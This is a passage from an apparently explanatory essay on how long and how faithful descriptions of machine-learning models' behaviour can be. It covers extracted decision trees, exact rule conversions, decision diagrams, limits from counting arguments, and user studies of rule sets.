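Counting nodes understates the length of these trees, since the ten questions about protein-coding DNA contain 36 conditions. They are still compact compared with the tree that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the same data. That tree used 155 single-condition questions and was slightly less accurate.

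The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units, and Craven and Shavlik warned that some tasks might need very large trees. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven later applied TREPAN to networks that forecast exchange rates or controlled lifts. According to Li and colleagues, m-of-n questions are hard to use when there are many features, and several later methods went back to ordinary questions.

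### Sampling at the deeper leaves

Fewer inputs reach each leaf as a tree grows deeper. If each question splits the inputs in half, a leaf ten questions down receives about one input in 1,000. A program that draws inputs at random and discards those that don't reach that leaf would need around a million draws to collect 1,000 for it.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid this waste by sampling only inputs that reach the leaf in question. They first approximate the distribution of inputs by a mixture of bell curves. At each leaf, they cut the curves off at the limits set by the path, such as an age over 50, and sample from what remains. TREPAN also generated inputs that met the path's conditions, but it modelled each feature separately, whereas a mixture can preserve some of the relationships between features.

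Their program then chooses the question that most reduces Gini impurity. The impurity of a leaf is 1 − Σ p_y², where p_y is the share of inputs at the leaf for which the black box gives output y. It is zero when all the outputs are the same and one half when they are split evenly between two values. The program weights each leaf's impurity by the probability of reaching that leaf.

Bastani and colleagues used decision trees to describe two black boxes, a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features, and a controller that balanced a pole on a moving cart. At every size they tried, their trees were more faithful than those from CART, which uses only the fixed examples, and those from an older method that discards unsuitable draws. On other tasks, their lead over CART varied. Their trees had an F1 score of 0.956 against CART's 0.949 for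 a network that classified breast cancers, and 0.900 against 0.818 for a forest applied to prostate cancer data.

They also compared their 31-node trees with two kinds of rules. A rule list is a chain of "if" and "else if" statements, and a decision set consists of if-then rules without the "else". The trees were more faithful than the rule lists on both tasks, and more faithful than the decision set on the pole-balancing task. (The decision-set program could not cope with the 384 diabetes features.)

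But this comparison did not hold length constant. The diabetes rule list the researchers showed to readers had only eight rules and a default. The rule-learning programs also needed numerical features to be divided into ranges, which turned the four pole-balancing features into 28. The trees' advantage may therefore come as much from the rule-learning programs as from the format.

The tree was longer than the rule list but at least as easy to use. In a study with 46 graduate students who knew machine learning, participants answered questions about the diabetes model more accurately with the tree. In one question, they had to identify what other information the model needed about a group of patients to rate their risk. With the list, 65% answered correctly about patients taking arthritis medication, while 91% answered the corresponding question about a different group correctly with the tree.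 A rule far down a list applies only if all the earlier ones fail, and readers have to keep track of this themselves.

The diabetes tree also showed that the forest rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on preventing diabetes. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features overall, so a short ranking of features would have missed the pattern.

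### Trees for reviews and for abstracts

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, extracted trees from four text classifiers with the same architecture. Two sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The other two sorted abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv into computer science, mathematics and physics.

For each task, the researchers trained one network well and one badly. They stopped training the weaker Amazon network after one pass through the data instead of eight. They trained the weaker arXiv network on a single subtopic, such as quantum physics, from each subject. They then fitted one tree per class and pruned it using held-out examples.

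| Network | Network's accuracy (F1) | Trees' fidelity (F1) | Nodes in each tree | Depth of each tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, well trained | 0.90 | 0.85 | 5,535; 5,537 | 38; 45 |
| Amazon, underfitted | 0.81 | 0.82 | 6,405; 6,369 | 40; 40 |
| arXiv, well trained | 0.94 | 0.89 | 363; 565; 325 | 25; 24; 24 |
| arXiv, narrow training | 0.85 | 0.84 | 107; 263; 237 | 17; 28; 29 |

The trees extracted from the well-trained Amazon network were about ten times as large as those from its arXiv counterpart, and less faithful. The two networks were almost the same size, so this difference could not have been predicted from their size.

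Each network passes 150 filters over the text, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words, and keeps each filter's strongest response. The trees split on these 150 numbers rather than on words, so the method is not strictly black-box, and each tree replaces only the last layers of its network, which have about 23,000 weights in both cases. To apply a tree to a new review, a reader would also need the filters, which have another 90,000 weights, and a table of word vectors.

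A rough calculation in bits shows how much behaviour each description must cover before it saves more than its own length. Suppose each node takes one bit to mark as a question or a leaf, plus 15 bits for a question's feature and threshold or one bit for a leaf's answer. One Amazon tree then takes about 50,000 bits, and the three arXiv trees together take about 11,000. If the classes are equally common and the F1 scores are treated as rates of agreement, the Amazon tree saves 0.39 bits per review and the arXiv trees save 0.97 bits per abstract. The savings exceed the length of the Amazon tree after roughly 130,000 reviews, and the length of the arXiv trees after about 12,000 abstracts.

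### Why the review trees are larger

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni take the difference as a sign that the Amazon task is more complex. That may be right, but they also grew the Amazon trees on 100,000 reviews and the arXiv trees on only 6,000 abstracts. That is about 36 reviews per leaf for the well-trained Amazon network and 21 to 37 abstracts per leaf for the well-trained arXiv network. With only 6,000 reviews, the Amazon trees would almost certainly have been much smaller, and probably less faithful. A fair comparison would need trees grown on equal numbers of examples, ideally at several sizes.

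Decision trees may also suit abstracts better than reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that individual keywords can probably identify an abstract's subject, whereas many reviews mention both good and bad points that a classifier has to weigh. Trees are poor at this kind of weighing. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive whenever at least seven of 13 favourable signs are present. TREPAN could express this rule with one m-of-n question, but a tree that asks about one sign at a time needs 3,432 leaves to reproduce it exactly, because it can count the signs only by branching. A large tree may therefore represent a simple rule that trees cannot express briefly.

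The weaker networks allow a cleaner comparison because the task and features stay the same. The trees extracted from the underfitted Amazon network were larger and less faithful than those from the well-trained one, so the underfitted network was harder to describe in this format despite being a worse classifier. This may be because a network stopped early leaves many reviews close to the boundary between positive and negative, where small differences in the text change its output.

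The weaker arXiv network had smaller trees, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute to the network learning fewer patterns from its narrow training data. But its trees were less faithful, with a fidelity of 0.84 against 0.89 for the other network's. Pruning the other network's trees to the same size might have lowered their fidelity to 0.84, in which case the two networks would be equally hard to describe. One point on each network's length–fidelity curve is not enough to tell whether this would happen.

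A tree with 5,500 nodes is too long to read in full, but a single path through it can give a short explanation of one prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni collected the phrases that triggered the questions along each path, about two per text. They then showed people only the phrases that counted towards the predicted class and asked them to guess that class. On a scale from −1 to 1, the tree's phrases scored 0.64 for Amazon reviews, close to LIME's 0.69. Random phrases scored 0.12 or less. Some of the tree's phrases were hard to interpret, such as "imagined . The tips", which was its evidence for classifying a lukewarm review of kitchen tongs as positive.

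### What average fidelity hides

As with the chatbot's refusals, high average fidelity can hide failures on rare inputs. Extracted trees are prone to this because both TREPAN's ranking of leaves and the weighting in Gini impurity favour splits that affect many inputs. Reporting each leaf's reach and fidelity would help, and would take little extra work because the program already estimates both.

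Two trees with the same size and fidelity can also describe a model differently. If each matches a yes-or-no classifier on 85% of inputs, they may disagree with each other on up to 30%. The two trees for the well-trained Amazon network approximate the same decision, because every review is either positive or negative. Their sizes differ by only two nodes, but one is 38 questions deep and the other 45. Converting the network exactly into rules would prevent conflicting predictions, but two exact conversions could still be worded differently.

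Bastani and colleagues measured this instability by extracting ten trees from the same diabetes forest and counting how many nodes in corresponding positions applied the same test. With 2,000 samples per test, 52% matched on average, compared with 22% for the older method. With 20,000 samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. They proved that their trees converge on a single tree as the samples increase, but even with 20,000 samples, about a third of the nodes differed between extractions, so conclusions drawn from one test in one extracted tree may be unreliable.

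### Guarantees on extracted trees

A fidelity score from a test set is only an estimate. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, instead calculate how many queries are needed to guarantee a minimum fidelity. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the tree disagrees with the black box on no more than a share ε of inputs. If the tree makes no errors on the sample, the required number of queries is

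m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H| ε / δ),

where |H| is the number of trees that the program could have returned. Naming one of these trees takes log₂|H| bits, so the formula links the length of a description to the evidence it needs. With ε = 0.2, each extra bit requires about 3.5 more queries.

Ozaki and colleagues applied this to gender bias in four language models, two versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa, a BERT variant trained on more text. The models filled in the first word of sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer", and the researchers recorded whether each model rated "he" or "she" as more likely. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the formula required 124 queries for a tree with three questions and 321 for one with 18. Allowing up to 15 errors on the sample raised these numbers to 349 and 546.

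Trees with 18 questions met the strictest condition, which allowed no errors, for every model. Occupation mattered most. Half of the rules the researchers read from the trees linked "nurse" to "she", and most of the others linked industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he". An earlier study of the same models had found similar biases with a different method.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution from which the researchers drew their queries, in this case sentences built from one template. The template allows only 360 sentences, so querying the model on all of them would have given the exact fidelity without a guarantee. The method would be more useful where there are too many inputs to check. A bound of 20% also allows serious errors. Each of the eight occupations accounts for 12.5% of the sentences, so a tree could be wrong about every sentence on nurses and still be within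 the bound.

The theorem assumes that the black box behaves like one of the trees under consideration. If it doesn't, there may be no tree of the chosen size with few enough errors on the sample, and the guarantee then doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover TREPAN's practice of generating extra inputs for particular leaves, because this changes the distribution. Ozaki and colleagues leave that case to future work.

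### Approximations and explanations

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, distinguish approximating a black box from explaining it, a difference that a fidelity score can obscure. A description approximates the black box on some region of inputs if its error there is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error achievable by any description in the same format. An explanation must also have a complexity below some limit κ. On a length–fidelity curve, an approximation comes close to the highest point, and an explanation does so within a fixed length.

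By this definition, the trees for the Amazon network may be approximations, but they are too large to be explanations for anyone whose limit is 100 nodes. If no tree under 100 nodes comes close to the best fidelity, the network has no tree explanation for that reader. An approximation can also be inaccurate, because the definition compares its fidelity only with that of other descriptions in the same format.

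Fossemò and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that had learned to predict which of two Italian recipes a particular person would prefer, or to classify the preference as uncertain. They used ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to imitate the networks of ten users. Each rule adds or removes penalty points for a feature such as meat, vegetables or difficulty, and the recipe with the lower penalty wins. Rules have priorities, so a less important rule matters only when the more important ones leave a tie.

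Descriptions of at most five rules matched the whole network's output on about 65% to 74% of pairs. The best result was 73.7%, but average recall across the three possible outputs was only 47%, which suggests that the rules did poorly on the less common outputs. In a preliminary test, raising the limit from one rule to five increased fidelity by roughly 11% to 13%, but precision and recall generally fell by 2% to 9%, so the longer descriptions were probably worse on the rare cases.

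Some descriptions with fewer than two rules did almost as well, with a fidelity of up to 72.4%. Their rules referred to principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original 48 features. As with the trees built on the network's filters, the rule count leaves out the length of the definitions of the terms the rules use. Translating a component back into a few ingredients and cooking methods makes the rule readable but discards part of the information the rule used.

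Descriptions of a network's behaviour around a single pair of recipes were far more faithful. With moderate variations on the pair, fidelity was 86% with an average of 1.4 rules. With tiny variations, it was 98% with one rule, but the network often gave the same output for more than 90% of the examples, so there was little to describe. These figures exclude the 5% to 10% of pairs for which ILASP returned no rules. Each local description covers only one pair and its close variants, so describing 100 pairs at 1.4 rules each would take about 140 rules, compared with five for the whole network.

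## Exact descriptions and why some are too long to read

The trees in the previous section only approximated their networks. For some small networks, researchers can write a description with no errors by working from the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. They can't do this with a black box, because its weights are hidden. The result is still a description of behaviour, because it links inputs to outputs without mentioning the neurons in between, but it can be extremely long.

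### Turning weights into rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, introduce their method with a toy network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Each of these five values has its own input, which is 1 if the tomato has that value and 0 if it doesn't. Two neurons compute weighted sums of the inputs and replace any negative result with zero:

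n₁ = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network predicts "ripe" if n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. To turn this into rules, the method uses the fact that a tomato has exactly one colour and one size.

1. For a yellow tomato, the first sum is at most 1 + 2 − 5 = −2, so n₁ is zero. For a red one, n₁ is 1 if the tomato is medium or big and 0 if it is small.
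2. The second neuron turns out to give the same results. It is 1 for medium and big red tomatoes and 0 for all others.
3. The total therefore reaches 1 only for red tomatoes that are medium or big.

The final list has two rules, "red and big" and "red and medium", and any tomato that matches neither is unripe. These two rules replace the network's 15 weights and constants. A person would probably shorten them further, to "red and not small".

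For larger networks, the program works through the layers in order. It divides the possible inputs into regions, each described by a rule, where every neuron is either off or a weighted sum of the original inputs. It combines one layer's regions to get the next layer's, then keeps the final regions where the network's answer is yes. To combine rules quickly, the program requires each rule to name features in a fixed order without skipping any. As Lal and Mithal acknowledge, this splits some rules into several narrower ones, so a shorter exact list may exist.

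Lal and Mithal tested the method on four public datasets, using networks with nine hidden neurons. The networks predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a woman uses contraception, whether a nursery school admits a child and whether a car is acceptable to buyers. Each full list of rules matched its network on every input. They also made a shorter list for each network by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

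| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity of short list on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full list for Adult Income is longer than the network it describes. The network has 277 weights and constants, which take 8,864 bits at 32 bits each. Nearly all of the 12,802 rules have to specify at least six of the nine features, which takes about 12 bits or more per rule, so the list takes about 150,000 bits. Even a table of the network's outputs for all 108,864 inputs would be shorter, at one bit per output. The Nursery rules do compress their network's behaviour, taking under 5,000 bits compared with about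 6,200 for the network and 12,960 for the table.

### What the short lists leave out

For Adult Income, about 4% of the rules give a fidelity of 99.2%. The length–fidelity curve rises steeply and then has a very long flat part, which corresponds to rules for combinations of features that hardly ever occur. In the Cars list, by contrast, dropping just 19 of the 182 rules lowers fidelity to 94.5%.

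Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists to make them easier to understand. This is reasonable for Adult Income, but not for someone who wants to know where the Nursery or Cars network goes wrong. On the test examples that those networks misclassified, the short lists predicted the network's answer little more than half the time. The short lists can be wrong in only one way, by predicting no where the network says yes, because every rule they keep is exact. The missing rules cover feature combinations absent from the training data, where a network is probably more likely to make mistakes. (The Cars figure may rest on very few cases. All the scores reported for that column are multiples of one thirteenth, which suggests that there were only 13 errors.)

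A simplified version of TREPAN had an overall fidelity of 98.4% on Nursery, almost the same as the short list. Its fidelity on the network's errors was 87.5%, far above the list's 53.1%. A developer choosing between the two descriptions by overall fidelity would have had no reason to expect this difference.

### Decision diagrams

Trees often repeat the same questions on different branches. A decision diagram avoids some of this repetition by merging branches wherever the remaining questions would be the same. In an ordered binary decision diagram, every input is 0 or 1 and every path checks the inputs in the same order. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) converts neural networks into diagrams of this general kind. The method requires every neuron to output 0 or 1 as well.

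Their first example is a neuron with three inputs, which outputs 1 if

1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

Either A or B is enough to reach the threshold when C is 0, but both are needed when C is 1. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when at least two of the conditions A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0 hold.

A diagram for this neuron can start with A and then test B on either branch. If A and B are both on, the output is 1, and if both are off, it is 0. If exactly one is on, the output depends on C in the same way whichever one it is, so both branches lead to the same test of C. The diagram has four tests, while a tree would need five because it would test C twice. The diagram does not record the exact weights, and a neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1 has the same diagram.

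Joining branches saves much more when there are many inputs. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a neuron with n inputs needs only O(2^(n/2)) nodes, meaning no more than some fixed multiple of 2^(n/2). Halfway through the inputs, a diagram has at most 2^(n/2) branches. After that, the result depends only on whether the remaining inputs bring the sum up to the threshold. As fewer inputs remain, they can produce fewer different sums, so more branches can join.

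For a neuron with 256 inputs, this limit is still enormous, at around 10^38 nodes. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers, a second, much lower limit applies. The diagram then needs at most O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. This is because the diagram only has to track the running total after each input, and at most about W totals leave the output undecided.

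Real-valued weights can be turned into whole numbers by rounding them to a few digits, but each extra digit makes W about ten times as large. Shi and colleagues tested this with single neurons that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in images of 16 by 16 black or white pixels. The neurons were right about 97.8% of the time with weights rounded to one digit, and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten attempts to build one ran out of memory. Each diagram is exact only for the rounded neuron. The researchers report how often the rounded neurons classified images correctly, which isn't the same as how often they agreed with the original neurons.

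### Networks that read digits

Shi and colleagues also converted whole networks without rounding, using sentential decision diagrams, a related format that can be exponentially shorter. A network that distinguished zeros from ones with 98.74% accuracy became a diagram with 5,900 nodes, which is small given that it reproduces the network's output for all 2^256 possible images.

They then trained two networks to distinguish ones from twos, using the same architecture and changing only the random numbers that started the training. Their accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%, but the first network's diagram had 1,298 nodes and the second's had 203. Network size is therefore a poor guide to the length of an exact description, as it was for the trees extracted from the review and abstract classifiers. The network with the shorter description was also more fragile. On average over all possible images,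 changing 3.62 pixels was enough to change its answer, compared with 11.77 for the other. One pair of networks can't show whether short descriptions and fragility usually go together.

A diagram with 5,900 nodes is meant for a program to read, not a person. The program can use it to answer questions that would otherwise require checking every image. For example, the researchers found three pixels in one image of a zero that, when white, make the first network classify the image as a zero whatever the other 253 pixels show. The researchers filled in the other pixels to make a picture that looks like a one, and the network still classified it as a zero.

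This statement about three pixels is very short and exact, and it covers 2^253 images. But nearly all of those images look like random dots, so the statement wouldn't help much in predicting how the network handles real handwriting.

Exact statements about single decisions can also become long. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a classifier that diagnoses a patient, Rob, with a disease. One exact reason for the diagnosis is that Rob has diabetes and blood type A. A more general reason is that he has diabetes and either has blood type A or B, or has type AB and is underweight or overweight. The longer reason applies to more patients and is correct for all of them. Darwiche notes that such reasons can be too complex for people to interpret when the classifier is larger.

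### Why no format is short for every model

A better format can shorten the descriptions of some models, but no format can shorten them all. Suppose a model takes n inputs, each of which is on or off, and answers yes or no. There are 2^n combinations of inputs, and the model could give either answer to each one, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions. That is 16 functions for two inputs and 2^1,048,576 for 20.

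*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) compares this with the number of descriptions available. In any language, at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions can have a description of k bits or fewer, because there are only that many bit strings of those lengths. (The smaller limit of 2^k given earlier applies to codes in which no description is the beginning of another.) Most functions of 20 inputs therefore need about 1,048,576 bits, as many as a table that lists the answers. Fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than that.

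For most functions, allowing errors on 10% of the inputs shortens the description by less than half. Correcting those errors takes about 492,000 bits, so the description itself still has to supply the other 557,000.

These figures apply to functions picked at random, and trained networks are far from random. The Adult Income network takes fewer than 9,000 bits to describe, while a typical function on the same inputs would take more than 100,000. The counting argument therefore shows only that a format with short descriptions for some models must have long ones for others, not that any particular network lacks a short description.

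Rao also proves that any description simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The result holds because a description that agreed with the model on every input would compute the same function and so have the same complexity. A description much shorter than the network can still be perfectly accurate when the network has far more parameters than its behaviour requires, as the tomato network does.

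Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. That may be true of a rule meant to cover every possible model, but a regulator could still demand a short, accurate description of a particular model that has one.

### The same behaviour in different formats

Parity, for example, has a short description in one format and one too long to read in another. With 20 inputs, one English sentence describes it completely: "The model outputs yes if an odd number of its inputs are on."

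An ordered decision diagram needs 39 nodes, with one for the first input and two for each of the other 19 (one for when the count so far is odd and one for when it is even). A tree can't merge these branches, and it can't stop early because the answer always depends on the last input, so it needs a separate leaf for each of the 1,048,576 input combinations.

Parity is an extreme case, but a model that weighs evidence also suits some formats much better than others. The earlier classifier, which requires at least seven of 13 favourable signs, needs only 49 nodes in a diagram, because the diagram just has to track how many signs have been present and how many absent.

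| Format | Odd number of 20 inputs | At least 7 of 13 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| English | One sentence | One sentence |
| Decision diagram | 39 nodes | 49 nodes |
| Separate rules for each way to get a yes | 524,288 rules | 1,716 rules |
| Decision tree | 1,048,576 leaves | 3,432 leaves |

A smaller tree would be almost useless for parity. If a path leaves out even one input, its prediction is wrong half the time, so a tree with 1,000 leaves could reach a fidelity of at most about 50.05%.

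### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Programming languages don't differ this much. As noted in connection with PREMISE, the invariance theorem of Kolmogorov complexity says that the shortest programs for the same output in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant. An interpreter for the first language can be written in the second, and any program in the first language will run in the second if the interpreter is included. The shortest program in the second language is therefore longer by at most the length of the interpreter.

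The theorem is of little help to a human reader, partly because the constant can be larger than the whole description. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 estimate that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*, but it could reverse the ranking of almost any two descriptions short enough to read comfortably. The five rules for a chatbot's refusals, for example, took only 150 bits. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) calls the theory "inherently asymptotic" for this reason, meaning that its results are useful only for longer and longer strings.

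The theorem doesn't cover restricted formats such as trees, and the difference in size between a tree and a diagram for parity grows without limit as the number of inputs increases. Grünwald explains that practical versions of MDL use restricted formats so that a program can calculate the length of the shortest description. In these formats, some regular behaviour will look irregular.

Even between two general-purpose languages, the theorem compares only lengths. A person must also know how to read the format, much as a computer needs an interpreter. Learning to read decision diagrams might be worthwhile for an auditor who will study hundreds of them, but not for a customer who wants to know why a bank rejected one application.

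### Tic-tac-toe and Go

Even if none of the formats above suits a model, its behaviour might have a short description in some other language. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that for many interesting tasks there is probably no such description. The paper compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows how many rules it would take to play Go as well as the best programs, and people have long tried, with little success, to capture the game in instructional books.

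They expect the importance of the rules for Go to have a heavy tail. The first few rules would help most, but the many remaining rules would still contain a lot of information. For example, an invented model's behaviour might consist of separate rules in which rule k has weight 1/k, so the second rule accounts for half as much behaviour as the first, the third for a third as much, and so on. The share covered by the first ten rules then depends on how many rules there are in total.

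| Rules in total | Covered by the first ten | Rules needed to cover half | Rules needed to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 8 | 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | About 750 | About 237,000 |

If each rule instead had half the weight of the one before, the first ten would cover 99.9% of the behaviour, however many rules there were. Whether a short summary can be good therefore depends on how quickly the weights fall as well as on the number of rules. In the Adult Income list, the weights fall steeply at first and the later rules add almost nothing, whereas Qwen2.5-7B's scattered TypeScript mistakes, described earlier, were closer to the heavy-tailed case.

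Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect heavy tails in models that encode many facts about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song features red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a description of someone's knowledge has to list them. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of object, or answers questions about them, would have to contain many such facts too.

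The comparison with games is an imperfect guide to behaviour descriptions, because playing well is different from predicting a particular player. Two programs that never lose at tic-tac-toe may choose different moves when several are safe. The three rules describe what good play requires, but predicting every move of one program might take a longer description. Conversely, a weak Go program that always played on the first empty point would be very easy to describe.

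### Ways around a long description

People can summarise a complicated system at a higher level. Physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without listing the position of every atom. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) makes a similar comparison with the equations for fluids, which work well even though they ignore the particles. Sarkar argues that readers can absorb only so much information, so explanations must leave out more as models grow. He adds that pictures can sometimes convey more than text for the same effort. But the digit networks suggest that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much an explanation must leave out.

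Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with gases carries over to brains or to networks with similar abilities. The atoms in a gas are interchangeable and keep no lasting record of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of years of experience. They accept that an imprecise summary could help predict something specific, such as eye movements, but they don't expect a compact summary to reproduce performance on tasks where the world is complicated.

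A high-level summary of the gas, such as its temperature and pressure, predicts how hard the gas pushes on its container but not where a given atom will be. Similarly, "this chatbot refuses about 10% of requests" may be accurate and useful to someone planning a service, but it barely helps predict how the chatbot will answer the next request.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest describing how a network came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code specifies the architecture, the learning rule and the goal of training, and researchers can use it to build and improve other networks.

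However, this recipe does little to help a reader predict an output. The two networks that distinguished ones from twos came from almost the same recipe, yet their exact descriptions differed more than sixfold in size. To recover a particular network, the reader would have to rerun the training with the same data and starting random numbers. The data can be far longer than any description considered here. Sarkar calculates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the roughly 245 billion words used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For many models, outsiders can't get the data at all.

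Restricting the inputs is often more practical. A table for all combinations of 20 inputs takes over a million bits, but if readers care about only 1,000 of those combinations and have a list of them, the answers take at most 1,000 bits. Rao shows that a description of a limited region can be much simpler than one of the whole model and still be accurate in that region. The local rules for pairs of recipes in the previous section are an example.

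Describing a model only on a chosen set of inputs becomes a problem if the model later receives inputs from outside that set. Lal and Mithal's short lists, which cover only cases from the training data, had this problem when describing the mistakes of the Nursery and Cars networks.

### Whether understanding requires compactness

Lillicrap and Kording believe that, so far at least, a compact description has been necessary for meaningful understanding. In a draft dated September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, offer a theory that partly supports this and partly explains why it needn't always be true. On their view, someone understands a subject if they have a mental model of how its parts are related that helps them predict and compress what happens. Such a model M should make

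L(D|M) + λL(M)

as small as possible for future data D. This is the total length of a two-part code, except that λ sets how much weight to give to brevity. Holtzman and colleagues put their weight on the residual instead.

The need to predict well doesn't by itself favour a short model, because added detail may improve predictions. Limited memory favours models a person can hold in mind, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that this doesn't explain why people value a few elegant principles. They think the reason is mainly social. People have to show that they understand a subject before others will trust them, and teachers have to pass on what they know through a limited amount of talk or text.

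A system that faces no such demands can predict well with a model too complicated to explain. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding" and give today's neural networks as examples. People can also understand things they can't put into words. A chess grandmaster may see at once which side has the better position without being able to state a rule for it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this also involves compression, because the grandmaster handles new positions without having memorised each one.

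If they are right, understanding requires some compression but not a description short enough to read. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it on people. The argument also matters less for behaviour descriptions than it might seem. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year may be good at predicting its refusals, but a regulator can't use that knowledge until the person finds a way to write it down.

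A short description isn't necessarily easy to understand either. Queloz and Beckmann mention that in 1917 the logician Jean Nicod reduced the basic principles of propositional logic to one formula with a single symbol, ↑, which means "not both". In this notation, "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Ordinary reasoning gets longer and harder to follow, so the usual symbols for "and", "or" and "not" are worth keeping. For someone studying the structure of logic itself, though, discovering that one symbol is enough is an advance.

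## What longer rule sets cost human readers

Nicod's formula shortens the basic principles of logic but slows down anyone who reasons with it. Researchers have looked for a similar slowdown by timing people as they used rule sets of different lengths. Most of these rule sets were decision sets, the unordered if-then rules that Bastani and colleagues compared with trees. A reader can go straight to the rule that fits a case, which a rule list doesn't allow. But a case may fit no rule, or several that give different answers, so a decision set also needs a default answer and a way to break ties.

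### BETA and MUSE

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduced BETA, a program that uses a decision set to imitate a black box. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) developed BETA into MUSE. Both arrange their rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner rules give the model's output for different members of that group.

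The programs collect combinations of features that are common in the data and search for the rule set that minimises

λ₁ · conditions + λ₂ · shared features + λ₃ · overlap − λ₄ · coverage + λ₅ · disagreement.

Disagreement counts the cases where a rule gives a different answer from the black box. Coverage counts the cases that fit at least one rule, and overlap counts those that fit two. Shared features appear on both the outer and inner levels. MUSE also had fixed limits of 20 rules, five groups, and seven conditions in each outer or inner part.

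As with LIME, errors and conditions have no common unit, so someone has to choose the weights. Lakkaraju and colleagues started each weight at 100 and lowered them one at a time until the rule set broke a limit on coverage, overlap or disagreement. They proved that their search reaches about a fifth of the best possible score. The guarantee is weak because the score includes large constants that keep it positive. With weights of similar size, even an empty rule set would reach that fraction.

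MUSE and other programs were tested on a five-layer neural network that predicted depression from the health records of about 33,000 people. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE's fidelity was about 80%, while rival programs needed at least 20 conditions per rule to match it. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues report a fidelity of about 85% for BETA, also with an average of ten conditions per rule. BETA also reached about 85% with five groups, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models.

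These descriptions may still be fairly long, since 20 rules with ten conditions each add up to 200 conditions. A fidelity of 80% would also be unimpressive if, say, the network classed 75% of people as healthy.

In a user study, 33 people each received one of three rule sets describing the network and answered five questions about it. For one question, they had to say whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be classed as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE rules customised to each question, with outer conditions based on the features mentioned in that question.

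| Rule set | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable Decision Sets (one level) | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list (ordered rules) | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The BETA and MUSE papers contain identical results, so they count as one study. Customising the rules halved the time readers needed, probably because they could find the relevant group at once. But customising a description requires knowing in advance what the reader will ask.

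The scores measure how well people understood the rules, not how well they predicted the network. If someone applies the rules correctly 94.5% of the time and the rules match a yes-or-no model 80% of the time, that person would match the model about 77% of the time, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. The rule sets also differed in arrangement and possibly in length, so the study can't isolate the effect of an extra rule on readers.

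### Experiments that changed one thing at a time

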